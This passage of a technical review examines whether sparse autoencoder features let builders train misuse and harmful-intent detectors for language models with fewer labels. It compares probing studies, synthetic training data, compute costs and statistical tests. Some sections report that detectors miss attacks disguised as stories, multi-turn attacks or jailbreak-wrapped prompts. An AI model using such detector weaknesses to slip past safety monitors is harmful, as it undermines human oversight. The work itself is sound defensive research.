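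Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built a bioweapons detector this way in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They started from a constitution, a document that sets out which content is permitted and which is restricted. Claude models used it to generate about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The researchers then varied the prompts by translating them, encoding them in ciphers or putting them into jailbreak templates. The harmful half of the test set included about 4,000 dangerous questions, disguised partly with methods that were not in the training data, and 2,500 prompts that red-teamers (people paid to attack the system) had used to get harmful answers.

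The two best linear probes performed between two dedicated classifiers that would need 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. One probe used prompted probing. The other, an EMA probe, scored every token and took the highest value of a running average. All the classifiers had trained on the same synthetic prompts, and the comparison covered false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. So a probe can learn from synthetic examples to detect attacks that people wrote. However, Cunningham and colleagues did not vary the number of synthetic examples or train on real ones, so it is unclear how many real labels the 70,000 prompts replaced.

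Tyagi and Heimersheim's results suggest that synthetic examples can modestly reduce the need for real ones. They gave GPT-4o-mini between 1 and 10 real spam emails and asked it to write more. Doubling the number of positives with synthetic emails raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. But when synthetic emails brought the total to 10 or 20 times the number of real ones, performance fell, especially when there were very few real emails to start with. GPT-4o-mini had only those few emails to work from, and some of the ones it wrote were very similar to each other.

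Synthetic data may be most useful for kinds of example that the builder lacks entirely. Kramár and colleagues used synthetic conversations for attacks that develop over several turns, but put only 41 in the training set. That was probably too few, since their selected probe missed three times as many multi-turn attacks as short ones. They conclude that handling varied traffic takes diverse training data as well as a better probe design. But training coverage is not the only thing that affects how many attacks a probe misses. The same probe missed 2.4% of attacks wrapped in known jailbreaks and 42% of attacks disguised as stories, though it had trained on neither.

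### The generator's style

The main objection to synthetic data is that it has its own spurious cues. A probe that seems to detect fraud may have learned to recognise text written by GPT-4o-mini. The high score for word counts in AxBench was a sign of this risk. Human-written datasets have similar problems. David and Fomin cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which probes for malicious prompts had learned trigger words and instruction patterns. The probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but failed on new datasets.

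Tyagi and Heimersheim's method makes this problem worse because it adds synthetic positives but uses only real emails as negatives. When synthetic emails double the number of positives, half of the positives are synthetic. When they increase the number 20-fold, 95% are synthetic, so the generator's style separates the classes almost perfectly. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that overfitting to this style explains the fall in performance.

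Supporters of synthetic data can reply that generating both classes fixes this. In Cunningham and colleagues' training set, the same models generated the harmless and harmful prompts, so style alone could not distinguish them. The test on prompts by human red-teamers is also some evidence that the probes had learned more than style, but it is incomplete because the red-teamers were attacking a different system and could not adapt to the probes.

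A builder who generates examples of both classes still needs real ones for testing. Cunningham and colleagues found that classifiers with only their last layers retrained had a much higher loss on the synthetic data than fully trained models that did equally well on the test set. A builder who chose a detector by its synthetic validation loss could easily have rejected a good one. Any real examples used to make that choice count toward the label budget.

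Dictionary features might help here in two ways. Cunningham and colleagues mention that SAEs can reveal spurious correlations in training data, as the full-stop feature did in the ChatGPT dataset. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiment, only SAE probes continued to improve at 10 and 20 times the number of real emails, possibly because the L1 penalty left out style features once a few spam features had separated the classes. That result comes from a single dataset and needs repeating.

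### What each method costs

Asking a question about every message uses extra inference, and the amount depends heavily on how the builder adds the question. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, append an instruction of about 30 tokens to the model's cached intermediate results for the message, read the activation and then restore the cache, so the reply is unaffected. Tillman and Mossing instead reformat the conversation, so the model has to process it a second time. One pass over the conversation can serve every category if the question comes only at the end, but naming the category at the beginning requires a new pass for each.

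For a message of 1,000 tokens, ten categories and a question of 30 tokens each, the extra processing is as follows.

| Arrangement | Extra tokens per message |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations already computed | 0 |
| Ten questions appended to the cached message | 300 |
| One pass over the reformatted message, then ten questions | 1,300 |
| Category named before the message, ten separate passes | about 10,300 |

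Zhang and colleagues reduce the computation further by replacing the written question with one to five learned vectors. They process these with a small module that many models already have for predicting several tokens ahead, and each additional category adds less than 1% more computation. However, learning the vectors requires labelled examples, which aren't needed to write a question.

An SAE moves most of the compute to training. Collecting the activations for Tillman and Mossing's SAE meant running GPT-4o on about 144 billion tokens, as many as a 30-token question would use over 4.8 billion messages. With ten categories, and so ten questions per message, the token counts match at 480 million messages, before counting the compute for training the SAE itself. A large provider with many detectors could save enough compute to make up for this, but a small company probably could not unless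 a public SAE existed for its model. A new model would also need a new SAE, but it could use the same written questions.

Running the SAE takes little compute if the detector uses only some of its features. For Gemma 2 9B, computing all 131,072 features takes about 470 million multiplications per token, around 5% of the model's computation. Computing a thousand selected features takes less than 0.05%. Tillman and Mossing replaced their SAE's TopK rule with a fixed threshold when they built their probes, so each feature can be computed separately.

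Builders don't have to ask about every message. If a cheap probe screens the traffic first, the total cost per message is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2,$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the probe, $C_2$ is the cost of asking a language model, and $f$ is the share of harmless messages that the probe passes on. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

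With more labels, this kind of screening passes fewer harmless messages on to the prompted model. Suppose a builder uses difference in means as the first stage, with a separation of $6\sigma$ in 3,584 dimensions, and wants it to pass on 95% of the positives. With 16 labels, half of them positive, it would also pass on 68% of harmless messages. With 64 labels the share falls to 28%, and with 256 to about 2%. A dictionary feature that screened as well with 16 labels as difference in means does with 256 would save the builder either 240 labels or most of the prompts.

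## Whether the advantage at small sample sizes survives fair comparison

If dictionary features make a good classifier easier to find, they should help most when there are few labelled examples. Kantamneni and Engels tested this on text twice. In the forum post where they argued for features, SAE probes seemed to have an advantage at small sample sizes. A few months later, with a larger team and nearly twice as many datasets, they found no advantage at any sample size.

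### The first result

For the post, Kantamneni and Engels collected about 60 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising spam or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with between 2 and 1,024 examples, half of them positive, and tested each probe on 300 other examples. The SAE probe used the 100 features that differed most between the classes, from a dictionary of about a million. They compared it with five methods on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

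The SAE probe beat the best of the five in 27% of all combinations of dataset and sample size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. Both its largest wins and its largest losses came at small sample sizes.

The 35% win rate is hard to judge. Kantamneni and Engels picked the best raw-activation method using the test scores, which made it harder to beat. If the SAE probe and the five raw-activation methods were equally good and never tied, the SAE probe would win one time in six, so 35% would be impressive. But logistic regression was usually the best of the five, so the comparison is closer to one between two methods, where an equally good probe would win about half the time. Kantamneni and Engels described SAE probes as an additional tool, not a replacement.

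### Knowing when to use the SAE probe

A tool that wins a third of the time is useful only if the builder can tell in advance when it will win. For the later paper, Kantamneni and colleagues designed a test of this, which they call the "quiver of arrows". They imagine a builder who trains several kinds of probe, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and then measures that probe on test data. They run the procedure once with the five raw-activation methods and once with SAE probes added. The difference in test AUROC shows how much adding SAE probes helps that builder.

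Choosing probes by validation score matters because choosing them by test score can show a gain where none exists. With 300 test texts, half of them positive, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.022. If ten probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest of their test scores would be too high by 0.034 on average. Real probes share test texts, so the overestimate would be smaller, but it could still exceed the effect under study.

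The quiver test can also show no gain when the wins are real. Suppose that at some sample size the SAE probe is better than the raw-activation probe by 0.05 AUROC on 35% of datasets and worse by 0.05 on the other 65%. If the builder picks the better probe with probability $a$, adding the SAE probe changes the average AUROC by

$$0.05\,[\,0.35\,a - 0.65\,(1-a)\,] = 0.05\,(a - 0.65).$$

The builder has to choose correctly more than 65% of the time to break even. The table gives rough values of $a$ for two probes with an AUROC near 0.8, assuming every label serves for validation in turn and the probes' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

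| Labels | Chance of picking the better probe | Average gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 65% | 0.000 |
| 32 | 73% | 0.004 |
| 128 | 90% | 0.012 |
| Perfect choice | 100% | 0.018 |

Even if an SAE probe really were better on a third of datasets, a builder with 12 labels would gain nothing from it, because 12 labels are too few to identify those datasets. The post reports that SAE probes win 35% of the time. The paper measured whether a builder could benefit from those wins, so its finding of no average gain is compatible with the post's figure.

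### What else changed

The two studies also differed in several other ways.

| | Forum post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | about 60 | 113 |
| Features in the dictionary | about 1 million | about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million |
| Features kept by the SAE probe | 100 | 16 or 128 |
| Penalty in the SAE probe | L2 | L1 |
| Choice among raw-activation methods | test AUROC | validation AUROC |
| Main measure | share of wins | average change in test AUROC |

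The new way of choosing among raw-activation methods can't explain why the result became more negative. The old way chose by test score, which overstated how well the raw-activation probes performed, so dropping it should have improved the SAE probe's results relative to theirs.

The choice of SAE could have worked in the opposite direction. Kantamneni and Engels chose the million-feature dictionary because it beat the raw-activation methods most often on the test data, which probably made it look somewhat better than it was. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared all the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20, dictionary size hardly mattered, and the smaller ones did very slightly better on average. A higher L0, meaning more active features per token, helped, as did using more features in the probe. But they made this comparison with up to 1,024 training examples, so it doesn't show which dictionary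 is best with only ten.

They also picked layer 20 because the raw-activation methods did best there. This may put SAE probes at a small disadvantage. For some tasks, another layer could have a single feature that matches the category, while a raw-activation probe can usually work by combining weaker signals.

### Results with 2 to 1,024 examples

Kantamneni and colleagues used 20 sample sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so about nine were below 34. Adding SAE probes to the quiver did not meaningfully improve average performance across the 113 datasets at any size. With ample balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with a different public collection of SAEs and again found no average gain, although SAE probes had a larger advantage on a few datasets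 than they had on any dataset with Gemma.

In the abstract of the published version, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs occasionally do better on individual datasets, but they report that they could not design a combination of SAE and ordinary probes that consistently outperformed a combination of ordinary probes alone.

The evidence is weakest at the smallest sizes, where validation scores can hardly distinguish between probes. With two or three examples, the researchers chose settings on the training texts themselves, which nearly any probe can separate perfectly. With four examples, two of each class, there are only four positive-negative pairs to validate on. If the pairs were independent, a probe that ranks 70% of new pairs correctly would get all four right about 24% of the time. The builder in this experiment chooses from eleven probes (five on raw activations and six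 on SAE features), each with ten possible settings, so several will usually reach a perfect score.

Kantamneni and colleagues broke such ties in favour of the SAE probes, preferring the smallest dictionary and then the largest number of features. At the smallest sample sizes, the procedure therefore mostly picked SAE probes, and when every probe had a perfect score, it picked the one that uses 128 features from the 16,000-feature dictionary. In those cases the experiment compares this probe with a raw-activation probe and doesn't test selection.

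Another SAE probe may have a better chance of success than this one. In the post, the million-feature dictionary won most often, and the counting argument is a reason to use very few features. The L1 penalty can remove some of the 128, but the builder has to set its strength using the same few labels. The experiment doesn't show whether a builder with four or eight labels would do better by always using 16 features, or only one.

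### How small a gain the average could reveal

The researchers put 95% confidence intervals around their averages. The smallest average gain these intervals can exclude depends on how much the difference between the two kinds of probe varies across datasets. Suppose the standard deviation of that difference is 0.10, which seems plausible when both probes depend on which eight texts are in the training set. The average over 113 datasets would have a standard error of 0.009, and the interval would extend about 0.018 in each direction. That is narrow enough to make an average gain of 0.05 obvious, but not one of 0.01.

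Small differences in AUROC can correspond to a considerable saving in labels. Wu and Wei's fitted curve for factual statements on Qwen2.5-7B rises by about 0.02 between 16 and 24 labels. An SAE probe that scored 0.02 higher than a raw-activation probe at 16 labels would therefore save a third of the labels on that task. A fivefold saving would correspond to a difference of about 0.09.

Under these assumptions, the paper's result is strong evidence against the large savings expected from the counting argument, but much weaker evidence against a saving of a quarter or a third. Tsui and colleagues found a saving of about that size for proteins with 24 measured sequences, and it might be worth having for a builder who pays experts to label rare cases.

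### Unequal classes

Kantamneni and colleagues also varied the share of positives in the training data from 5% to 95% and matched it in the test data. The procedure chose SAE probes more often when the classes were very unequal, but, as before, adding them did not improve average performance. In the post, Kantamneni and Engels had run a similar test with only 34 training examples, so the most extreme mixture contained one or two examples of the rarer class. Performance dropped by about the same amount between the best and worst mixtures for SAE probes as for raw-activation probes.

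These experiments provide little evidence about rare misuse. A share of 5% is 500 times the rate of one message in 10,000 discussed earlier. Also, because the total number of examples is fixed, each extra negative replaces a positive, so neither experiment shows which method gains more when ordinary traffic supplies thousands of additional negatives.

### Wrong labels

Flipping some of the training labels at random is another way to make learning harder. It is closely related to having fewer labels. If a fraction $c$ of the labels in each class is wrong, the two class averages move towards each other, and the distance between them shrinks by a factor of $1-2c$. For difference in means, when the classes are not far apart, this has about the same effect as reducing the number of correct labels from $n$ to

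$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,(1-2c)^2.$$

With 1,024 labels, 30% wrong labels leave the equivalent of about 164 correct ones, 40% leave 41, and 45% leave 10.

In the post, Kantamneni and Engels compared the SAE probe with logistic regression, training both on 1,024 examples. The SAE probe did better on more than 40% of datasets when 30% of the labels were wrong, and on more than 60%, by larger margins, when the noise was higher. They suggested that a small set of meaningful features makes it harder to fit wrong labels. This was the post's most favourable result for the SAE probe, and it matches the idea that features help when the labels carry little information.

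Kantamneni and colleagues found that the SAE probe had no advantage on average when some training labels were wrong. They tested eleven noise levels from 0% to 50% and measured performance on correctly labelled test data. They compared logistic regression directly with the 128-feature SAE probe from the smallest dictionary, because the quiver procedure would have relied on validation labels that were also wrong. The SAE probe had the higher AUROC in many individual cases, but it performed poorly as the noise increased.

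The two results are not strictly comparable, because the post used the million-feature dictionary and a different penalty. Win counts are also hard to interpret at very high noise levels. When half the labels are wrong, the data contain nothing to learn and each probe is equally likely to win, so a win rate near 50% shows only that both probes failed.

### What the average hides

An average over 113 datasets depends on which datasets it includes. In Kantamneni and colleagues' collection, 21 tasks involve detecting whether a text contains a particular phrase, such as "living room" or "credit card". About 30 others involve a fact about a named person, place or work, such as whether an athlete plays basketball. Only four (toxicity, spam, hate speech and offensive language) resemble the categories in a content policy. Nobody chose this mixture to represent misuse detection.

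In the post, the difference between the two kinds of probe depended loosely on whether any single feature could do the task by itself. SAE probes had their largest wins under label noise on tasks about phrases, for which the dictionary often has a dedicated feature. If this pattern is general, it is more useful to ask whether the dictionary has a feature for the category at hand than whether SAE probes help on average. A builder could sometimes check that from the feature descriptions before using any labels.

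Some wins are misleading, however. In the post, SAE probes had a clear lead at small sample sizes in telling ChatGPT's text from human text, but the best feature for that dataset fired on full stops. If the dictionary already has a feature for an accident of data collection, an SAE probe can learn the accident from fewer examples than a raw-activation probe needs. On a test set with the same flaw, this looks like a saving in labels. CoLA, where SAE probes also had an early lead, has many doubtful labels.

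### Tests from 2026

More recent work has tried to improve the dictionary. *Beyond Token Scale* compares ordinary SAEs, which encode each token separately, with SAEs that encode the average activation of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Cross-Chunk, is trained to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage instead of reconstructing its own input. The idea is that neighbouring passages share a subject but not their exact wording, so the features should represent the subject rather than the wording.

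The classification test sorts scientific papers into eight fields, using 1 to 256 labels per field, or 8 to 2,048 in total. Cross-Chunk had the highest accuracy averaged over these sizes, and also the highest on papers from later years, at 82.9%.

This result favours Cross-Chunk over other SAEs, but raw activations are used as a baseline only in a separate test of document retrieval. The classifiers all use the same fixed penalty, which avoids using labels to tune it. But the same penalty restricts a representation with small values more than one with large values, so some of the differences between designs may come from scale. Adding a raw-activation probe, with its inputs on a comparable scale, would make this test directly relevant to whether dictionary features reduce the labelled data a detector needs.

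Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, report another improvement, a method with no encoder. It finds the features in each activation by repeated adjustment, so that overlapping features compete to explain the same evidence. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 524,000 features, it matched Gemma Scope at detecting concepts with single features, although it was trained on about 6 million tokens and Gemma Scope on 8 billion. It kept improving with larger dictionaries, while the other designs levelled off.

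Again, these gains are over other dictionaries, but they suggest that results from 2024 SAEs may not hold for later ones. However, Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight earlier designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found at most a slight upward trend in performance, which was not statistically significant.

Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, did compare SAEs with raw activations, one number at a time. They worked at the end of the network, where a matrix called the readout turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a number measuring how strongly it affects the scores. An activation's position along one of these directions can serve as a simple detector without further training.

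One study tested three language models with between 360 and 600 million parameters on three datasets covering emotions, news topics and film reviews. For each class, it used 600 labelled texts to choose the best single raw direction and, separately, the best single SAE feature, then measured AUROC on 1,200 other texts. The raw direction outperformed the average SAE in all 18 settings, by between 0.0002 and 0.1838. These settings covered only nine combinations of model and dataset, because each raw score was compared with SAEs at two levels of sparsity.

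This result is surprising if one expects an SAE to supply better axes than the model's own. But Xiao and Wilson used SAEs with only 1,024 features each, hardly more than the 896 dimensions of the activations in the smallest Qwen model, and trained them on only 2,400 texts per dataset. A public SAE has at least ten times as many features and was trained on billions of tokens.

The test also measures the quality of the best feature more than the number of labels needed to find it. Choosing one of about 1,000 candidates, and whether to reverse its sign, takes roughly 11 bits of information, so with 600 labels the choice depends little on chance. Repeating the selection with 10, 20 and 40 labels would show whether SAE features are at least easier to choose correctly.

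In another comparison with fewer than 100 labels, Tsui and colleagues found a small advantage for features on proteins in a like-for-like test. Tillman and Mossing also used fewer than 100 labels, on GPT-4o, but their SAE probes took input from more tokens than their raw-activation probes did.

### How much a small test can show

Studies of rare categories often have few positives for testing as well as for training, and a perfect score on a small test proves less than it seems to. If a detector has a true recall of $r$, the chance that it catches all of $m$ independent positives is $r^m$. The lowest recall that remains plausible at one-sided 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

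$$r_{\min} = 0.05^{1/m}.$$

| Positives, all caught | Recall supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A detector that catches 10 out of 10 test cases could easily miss a fifth of all cases in use. If it catches 9 out of 10, the result supports a claim of only 61% recall. By the same calculation, a detector has to process about 3,000 harmless messages without a false alarm to support a claim that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

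Comparing two detectors is harder still. Suppose an SAE probe catches all ten positives and a raw-activation probe catches seven of the same ten. They disagree on only three texts. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, so all three would favour the same detector a quarter of the time. That probability falls below 5% only when there are at least six disagreements, all in one detector's favour.

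AUROC uses more information, but it is also imprecise when the test set has few positives. With ten positives and unlimited negatives, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.065. A researcher would need roughly 800 test positives to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 between two probes on one category, if the probes' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Many published differences at small sample sizes are too small for their test sets to detect reliably.

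A larger test set removes only some of the uncertainty, because a probe trained on eight texts depends heavily on which eight they are. A huge test set would measure that probe precisely but wouldn't show whether another eight texts would have reversed the ranking. To find that out, the researcher has to train both kinds of probe again on new training samples.

### A fair test

A comparison that could settle whether dictionary features save labels would need the following steps.

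1. **Choose the design on other categories.** The researcher picks the layer, the dictionary, the number of features and the pooling method on a separate set of development categories, then keeps them fixed. Kantamneni and colleagues advise putting as much effort into the baseline as into the SAE probe, and this is the stage at which to do it.
2. **Give both methods the same material.** Both should read the same tokens and train on the same positives and negatives. One of the raw-activation baselines should be difference in means with a covariance correction estimated from unlabelled traffic.
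3. **Vary the number of positives.** Sizes of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 would cover the few-shot range. The researcher should run each size twice, once with equally many negatives and once with several thousand messages from ordinary traffic. Any further tuning has to use only the labels in that sample.
4. **Repeat each sample size.** If the difference between the two methods has a standard deviation of 0.05 AUROC from one training sample to another, 20 samples reduce the standard error from this source to about 0.011. Both methods should use the same 20 samples.
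5. **Report three strategies.** These are always using the SAE probe, always using the raw-activation probe, and choosing between them by validation score. The results would show whether SAE probes are better, and also whether a builder could tell when to use them.
6. **Test under realistic conditions.** The test set should contain several hundred positives, tens of thousands of ordinary negatives and some deliberately difficult ones. It should also include texts from a different source than the training examples, since SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression under distribution shift in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments. The results should include recall at the false-positive rate the operator would accept.
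7. **Convert the result into labels.** For a given level of performance, the researcher divides the number of labels that the raw-activation probe needs by the number that the SAE probe needs. A ratio of 1.5 means that the SAE probe saves a third of the labels.

The ratio will vary between categories, so the test needs many of them. If it typically varies by a factor of two in either direction (a standard deviation of one doubling), testing 30 categories would give the typical ratio to within a factor of about 1.3. That would distinguish a twofold saving from none, but a saving of a fifth might go unnoticed.

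A fair comparison would take far more labels than training the detectors it studies. Thirty categories with 300 test positives each require 9,000 labelled positives, and no one has that many examples of rare misuse. Researchers therefore have to use common categories, such as spam or toxicity. This probably favours dictionary features, which are less likely to cover rare categories.

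## Whether the dictionary contains the concept to be detected

An SAE probe can save labels only if a few features in the dictionary match the category. By the counting argument, finding one matching feature among 131,072 takes at least 17 labels, and finding a set of 20 takes about 280. If no small set matches, more labels won't help much. The best way to check for a match is to pick features using thousands of labelled examples, so that a poor result can't be due to an unlucky choice from a small sample.

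### Harmful intent in user prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test of this kind in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). They built detectors for harmful intent in messages to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A message counted as harmful if the user asked for help doing harm, whether or not the model refused.

The harmful requests in the training data came from HarmBench, a public collection of such requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The researchers made the task harder by wrapping some harmful requests in jailbreak text, mostly role-play scenarios. They also turned some into harmless tasks, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. The 3,850 test examples came from other datasets and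 included harmless prompts that sound toxic. The jailbreaks and harmless tasks used in the test examples did not appear in the training data.

Smith and colleagues found that SAE probes did worse on these shifted prompts than a linear probe on raw activations. They had expected the SAE probes to do best, since a probe limited to a few meaningful features has less room to learn accidental patterns. The raw-activation probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on shifted ones. The best single feature could not fit the training set. Probes with five or more features came close to the raw-activation probe, and with about 20 they fitted the training data, but they still did distinctly worse on the shifted prompts.

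Labels were not scarce, so the study tests whether the dictionary contains the concept and can't show which method would do better with only 20 labelled examples. The raw-activation probe was nearly perfect, so an SAE probe could at best have matched it. A member of the team replied to Marks that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that a large gap implied a failure to find the right concepts.

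The team suspected that the dictionary was wrong for the task. The public SAEs for this model had been trained on ordinary web text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's replies. Fine-tuning them on real conversations closed about half the gap to the raw-activation probe, and the best single feature then came close to the probe in some cases. Training new SAEs on conversations alone worked about as well as fine-tuning. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

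### What the reconstruction loses

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, $\hat{x}$, instead of the original activation. The reconstruction combines all the active features, so this probe doesn't depend on selecting the right ones. The table shows the drop in AUROC relative to the probe on raw activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Shifted prompts |
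|---|---|---|---|
| Public Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 matters more than it may seem. If the activations of the two classes form round clouds with equal scatter, a fall from 0.999 to 0.951 roughly halves the separation between the classes. Under the same assumption, if the operator allows false alarms on 1% of harmless messages, recall falls from 98% to 51%.

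This gives a rough value for the fraction $q$ of the separation that a dictionary keeps. With few labels, an SAE helps when $q^2 > \sqrt{d'/d}$, where $d$ and $d'$ are the numbers of noisy dimensions without and with the SAE. If $q$ is about 0.54, the SAE has to reduce 3,584 noisy dimensions to fewer than about 300 to save any labels. A probe on a few dozen features can meet this condition, so the lost separation doesn't rule out an advantage with few labels.

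The loss may occur because SAEs discard relevant information, as Smith and colleagues infer, or because the probe, which they trained on familiar prompts, learned a direction that transfers badly. In the second case, harmful prompts could still be separable from harmless ones in the reconstructions of the shifted prompts. Training a probe on those reconstructions would distinguish the two explanations.

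An SAE could plausibly discard a rare category. A category with base rate $\pi$ and separation $\delta$ adds about $\delta^2\pi$ to the variance that the SAE is trained to reconstruct. If the separation is $4\sigma$ and one message in 10,000 belongs to the category, that is $0.0016\,\sigma^2$, compared with $3{,}584\,\sigma^2$ of scatter over all dimensions. Ignoring the category would raise the reconstruction error by less than one part in a million.

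### Four explanations

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the poor result and suspect that several of them apply.

Harmful intent may be a fuzzy concept that depends on the values of whoever wrote the labels rather than on a few concepts that the model uses. If so, even a perfect dictionary would fail to isolate it. The researchers acknowledge that the linear probe's strong performance on datasets from other sources is a difficulty for this explanation. But a single direction can be the sum of many concepts, so a linear probe could detect harmful intent easily even if the task needs more features than a sparse probe is allowed to use.

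The other possible explanations are faults in the dictionary. It may represent the right concepts, but not cleanly. It may also lack some of the necessary directions, so that the probe has to approximate them with other features. Fine-tuning on conversations improved the results, which suggests that at least one of these problems was real. If rarity were the only cause, however, adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data should have helped. It didn't, although the team warn that noise between training runs could have hidden a modest effect.

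Finally, the dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as the true concept, in which case sparsity would not steer a probe towards the concept. An early version of the dataset had this problem. One of the features that best separated the classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the team then noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. The raw-activation probe would probably have learned the same accidental patterns, so it owes some of its success to the SAE, which helped reveal them.

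### Features that work only in English

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes under distribution shift on eight datasets and found that an SAE probe often generalised worse than a logistic regression on raw activations. They trained both on the original data, with plentiful labels, and tested them on 300 shifted examples per dataset. Two of the shifted datasets were existing, more extreme versions of tasks about grammar and logical entailment. They translated three others into another language, and changed the remaining three by altering how names were written or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

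The researchers then asked whether the detector had relied on irrelevant features or on relevant features that failed to transfer. The "living room" task supports the second explanation. Removing irrelevant features gained only 0.024 on the French sentences, whereas the feature for the phrase itself fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 in French. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature also responded more strongly to the English phrase than to any of the translations.

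In the forum discussion, Marks suggested that a fair test of interpretability would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones to allow. Removing the features that a language model judges irrelevant is a version of that test. Removal can't help much when the best feature is relevant but too narrow.

A builder with ten English examples would see no sign of this problem. The dictionary may well contain another feature for the French phrase, but the builder would need French examples, or a search of the descriptions, to find it. So even when the dictionary contains a concept, the builder may still need separate labels for each form in which it appears.

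### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary divides one concept among several features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied it with a simple concept, the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope SAE, the paper reports one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Each feature alone misses many positives, but a probe that uses both does much better. Using both requires few extra labels, as long as the labelled sample includes positives of both kinds.

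Absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one does, is harder to notice because it need not make the reconstruction worse. If a model represents both "starts with S" and the word "short" as directions, the SAE can add the first direction to its feature for "short". That one feature then reconstructs the activation as well as two separate features would.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a toy SAE with four features to learn. One was present in 25% of examples and the others in 5% each. When they occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, the SAE's feature for the common one stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. It then fired on 20% of examples instead of 25%, so its recall was 80%, even though the data contained no noise.

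The same thing happens in real SAEs. One feature in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as aligned with a linear probe for "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the concept to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with more in wider and sparser dictionaries. They also found that no SAE feature matched the linear probe.

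Absorption increases the number of labels a probe needs as well as reducing its recall. Suppose a category consists of ten equally common kinds of fraud, and each has its own feature that absorbs the general one. An SAE probe has to find all ten features. Eight random positives would include 5.7 of the ten kinds on average, which would limit the probe's expected recall to 57%. With 32 positives, the limit rises to 97%. A raw-activation probe could learn the shared direction from the first few kinds and apply it to the others.

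However, absorption can't explain the loss of 0.048 that Smith and colleagues measured on reconstructions. An absorbing feature still carries the general direction, so the reconstruction keeps that direction and a linear probe can find it there. The loss and the poor results of their sparse probes may therefore have different causes.

Absorption may also be partly fixable. Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest has to reconstruct the activation without help from the others, which encourages it to learn general features that fire whenever their concept is present. Smith and colleagues regard this method as substantial progress on absorption.

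### Dictionaries with known answers

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so a poor result with real activations could mean that the dictionary is flawed or that the concept never had a feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoid this problem in *SynthSAEBench* by generating artificial activations from features they chose. Their standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can occur only if its more general parent does.

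One study trained five SAE designs, each with 4,096 features, and tested each learned feature as a detector for the true feature closest to it. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common true features.

Every true feature here is a direction by construction, so the SAEs' errors can't come from fuzzy concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the errors come from the SAEs' designs and training. For a builder with few labels, though, 0.88 is rather encouraging, because the SAE learned its features without labels and used no tuned threshold. The logistic regression used about 1.6 million labelled activations, some of them to set a threshold for each feature. To judge label efficiency, we need to know how many labels the regression would need to reach 0.88, which Chanin and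 Garriga-Alonso did not measure. Their software generates about 300,000 examples a second, so this would be quick to measure.

The average of 0.88 also covers only concepts that the SAE had learned to some extent. With 4,096 features for 16,384 concepts, at least three quarters of the concepts have no feature of their own. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the same artificial model to compare concepts inside and outside the dictionary. He trained sparse probes on up to 1,024 examples, split equally between the classes, and assumed that the SAEs had learned the 4,096 most common concepts.

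Probes on 16 features were more than 99% accurate for single concepts inside the dictionary with almost every SAE, yet the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was only 0.56 to 0.79. A dictionary can therefore represent a concept imperfectly and still support a good detector, at least on balanced data with hundreds of labels.

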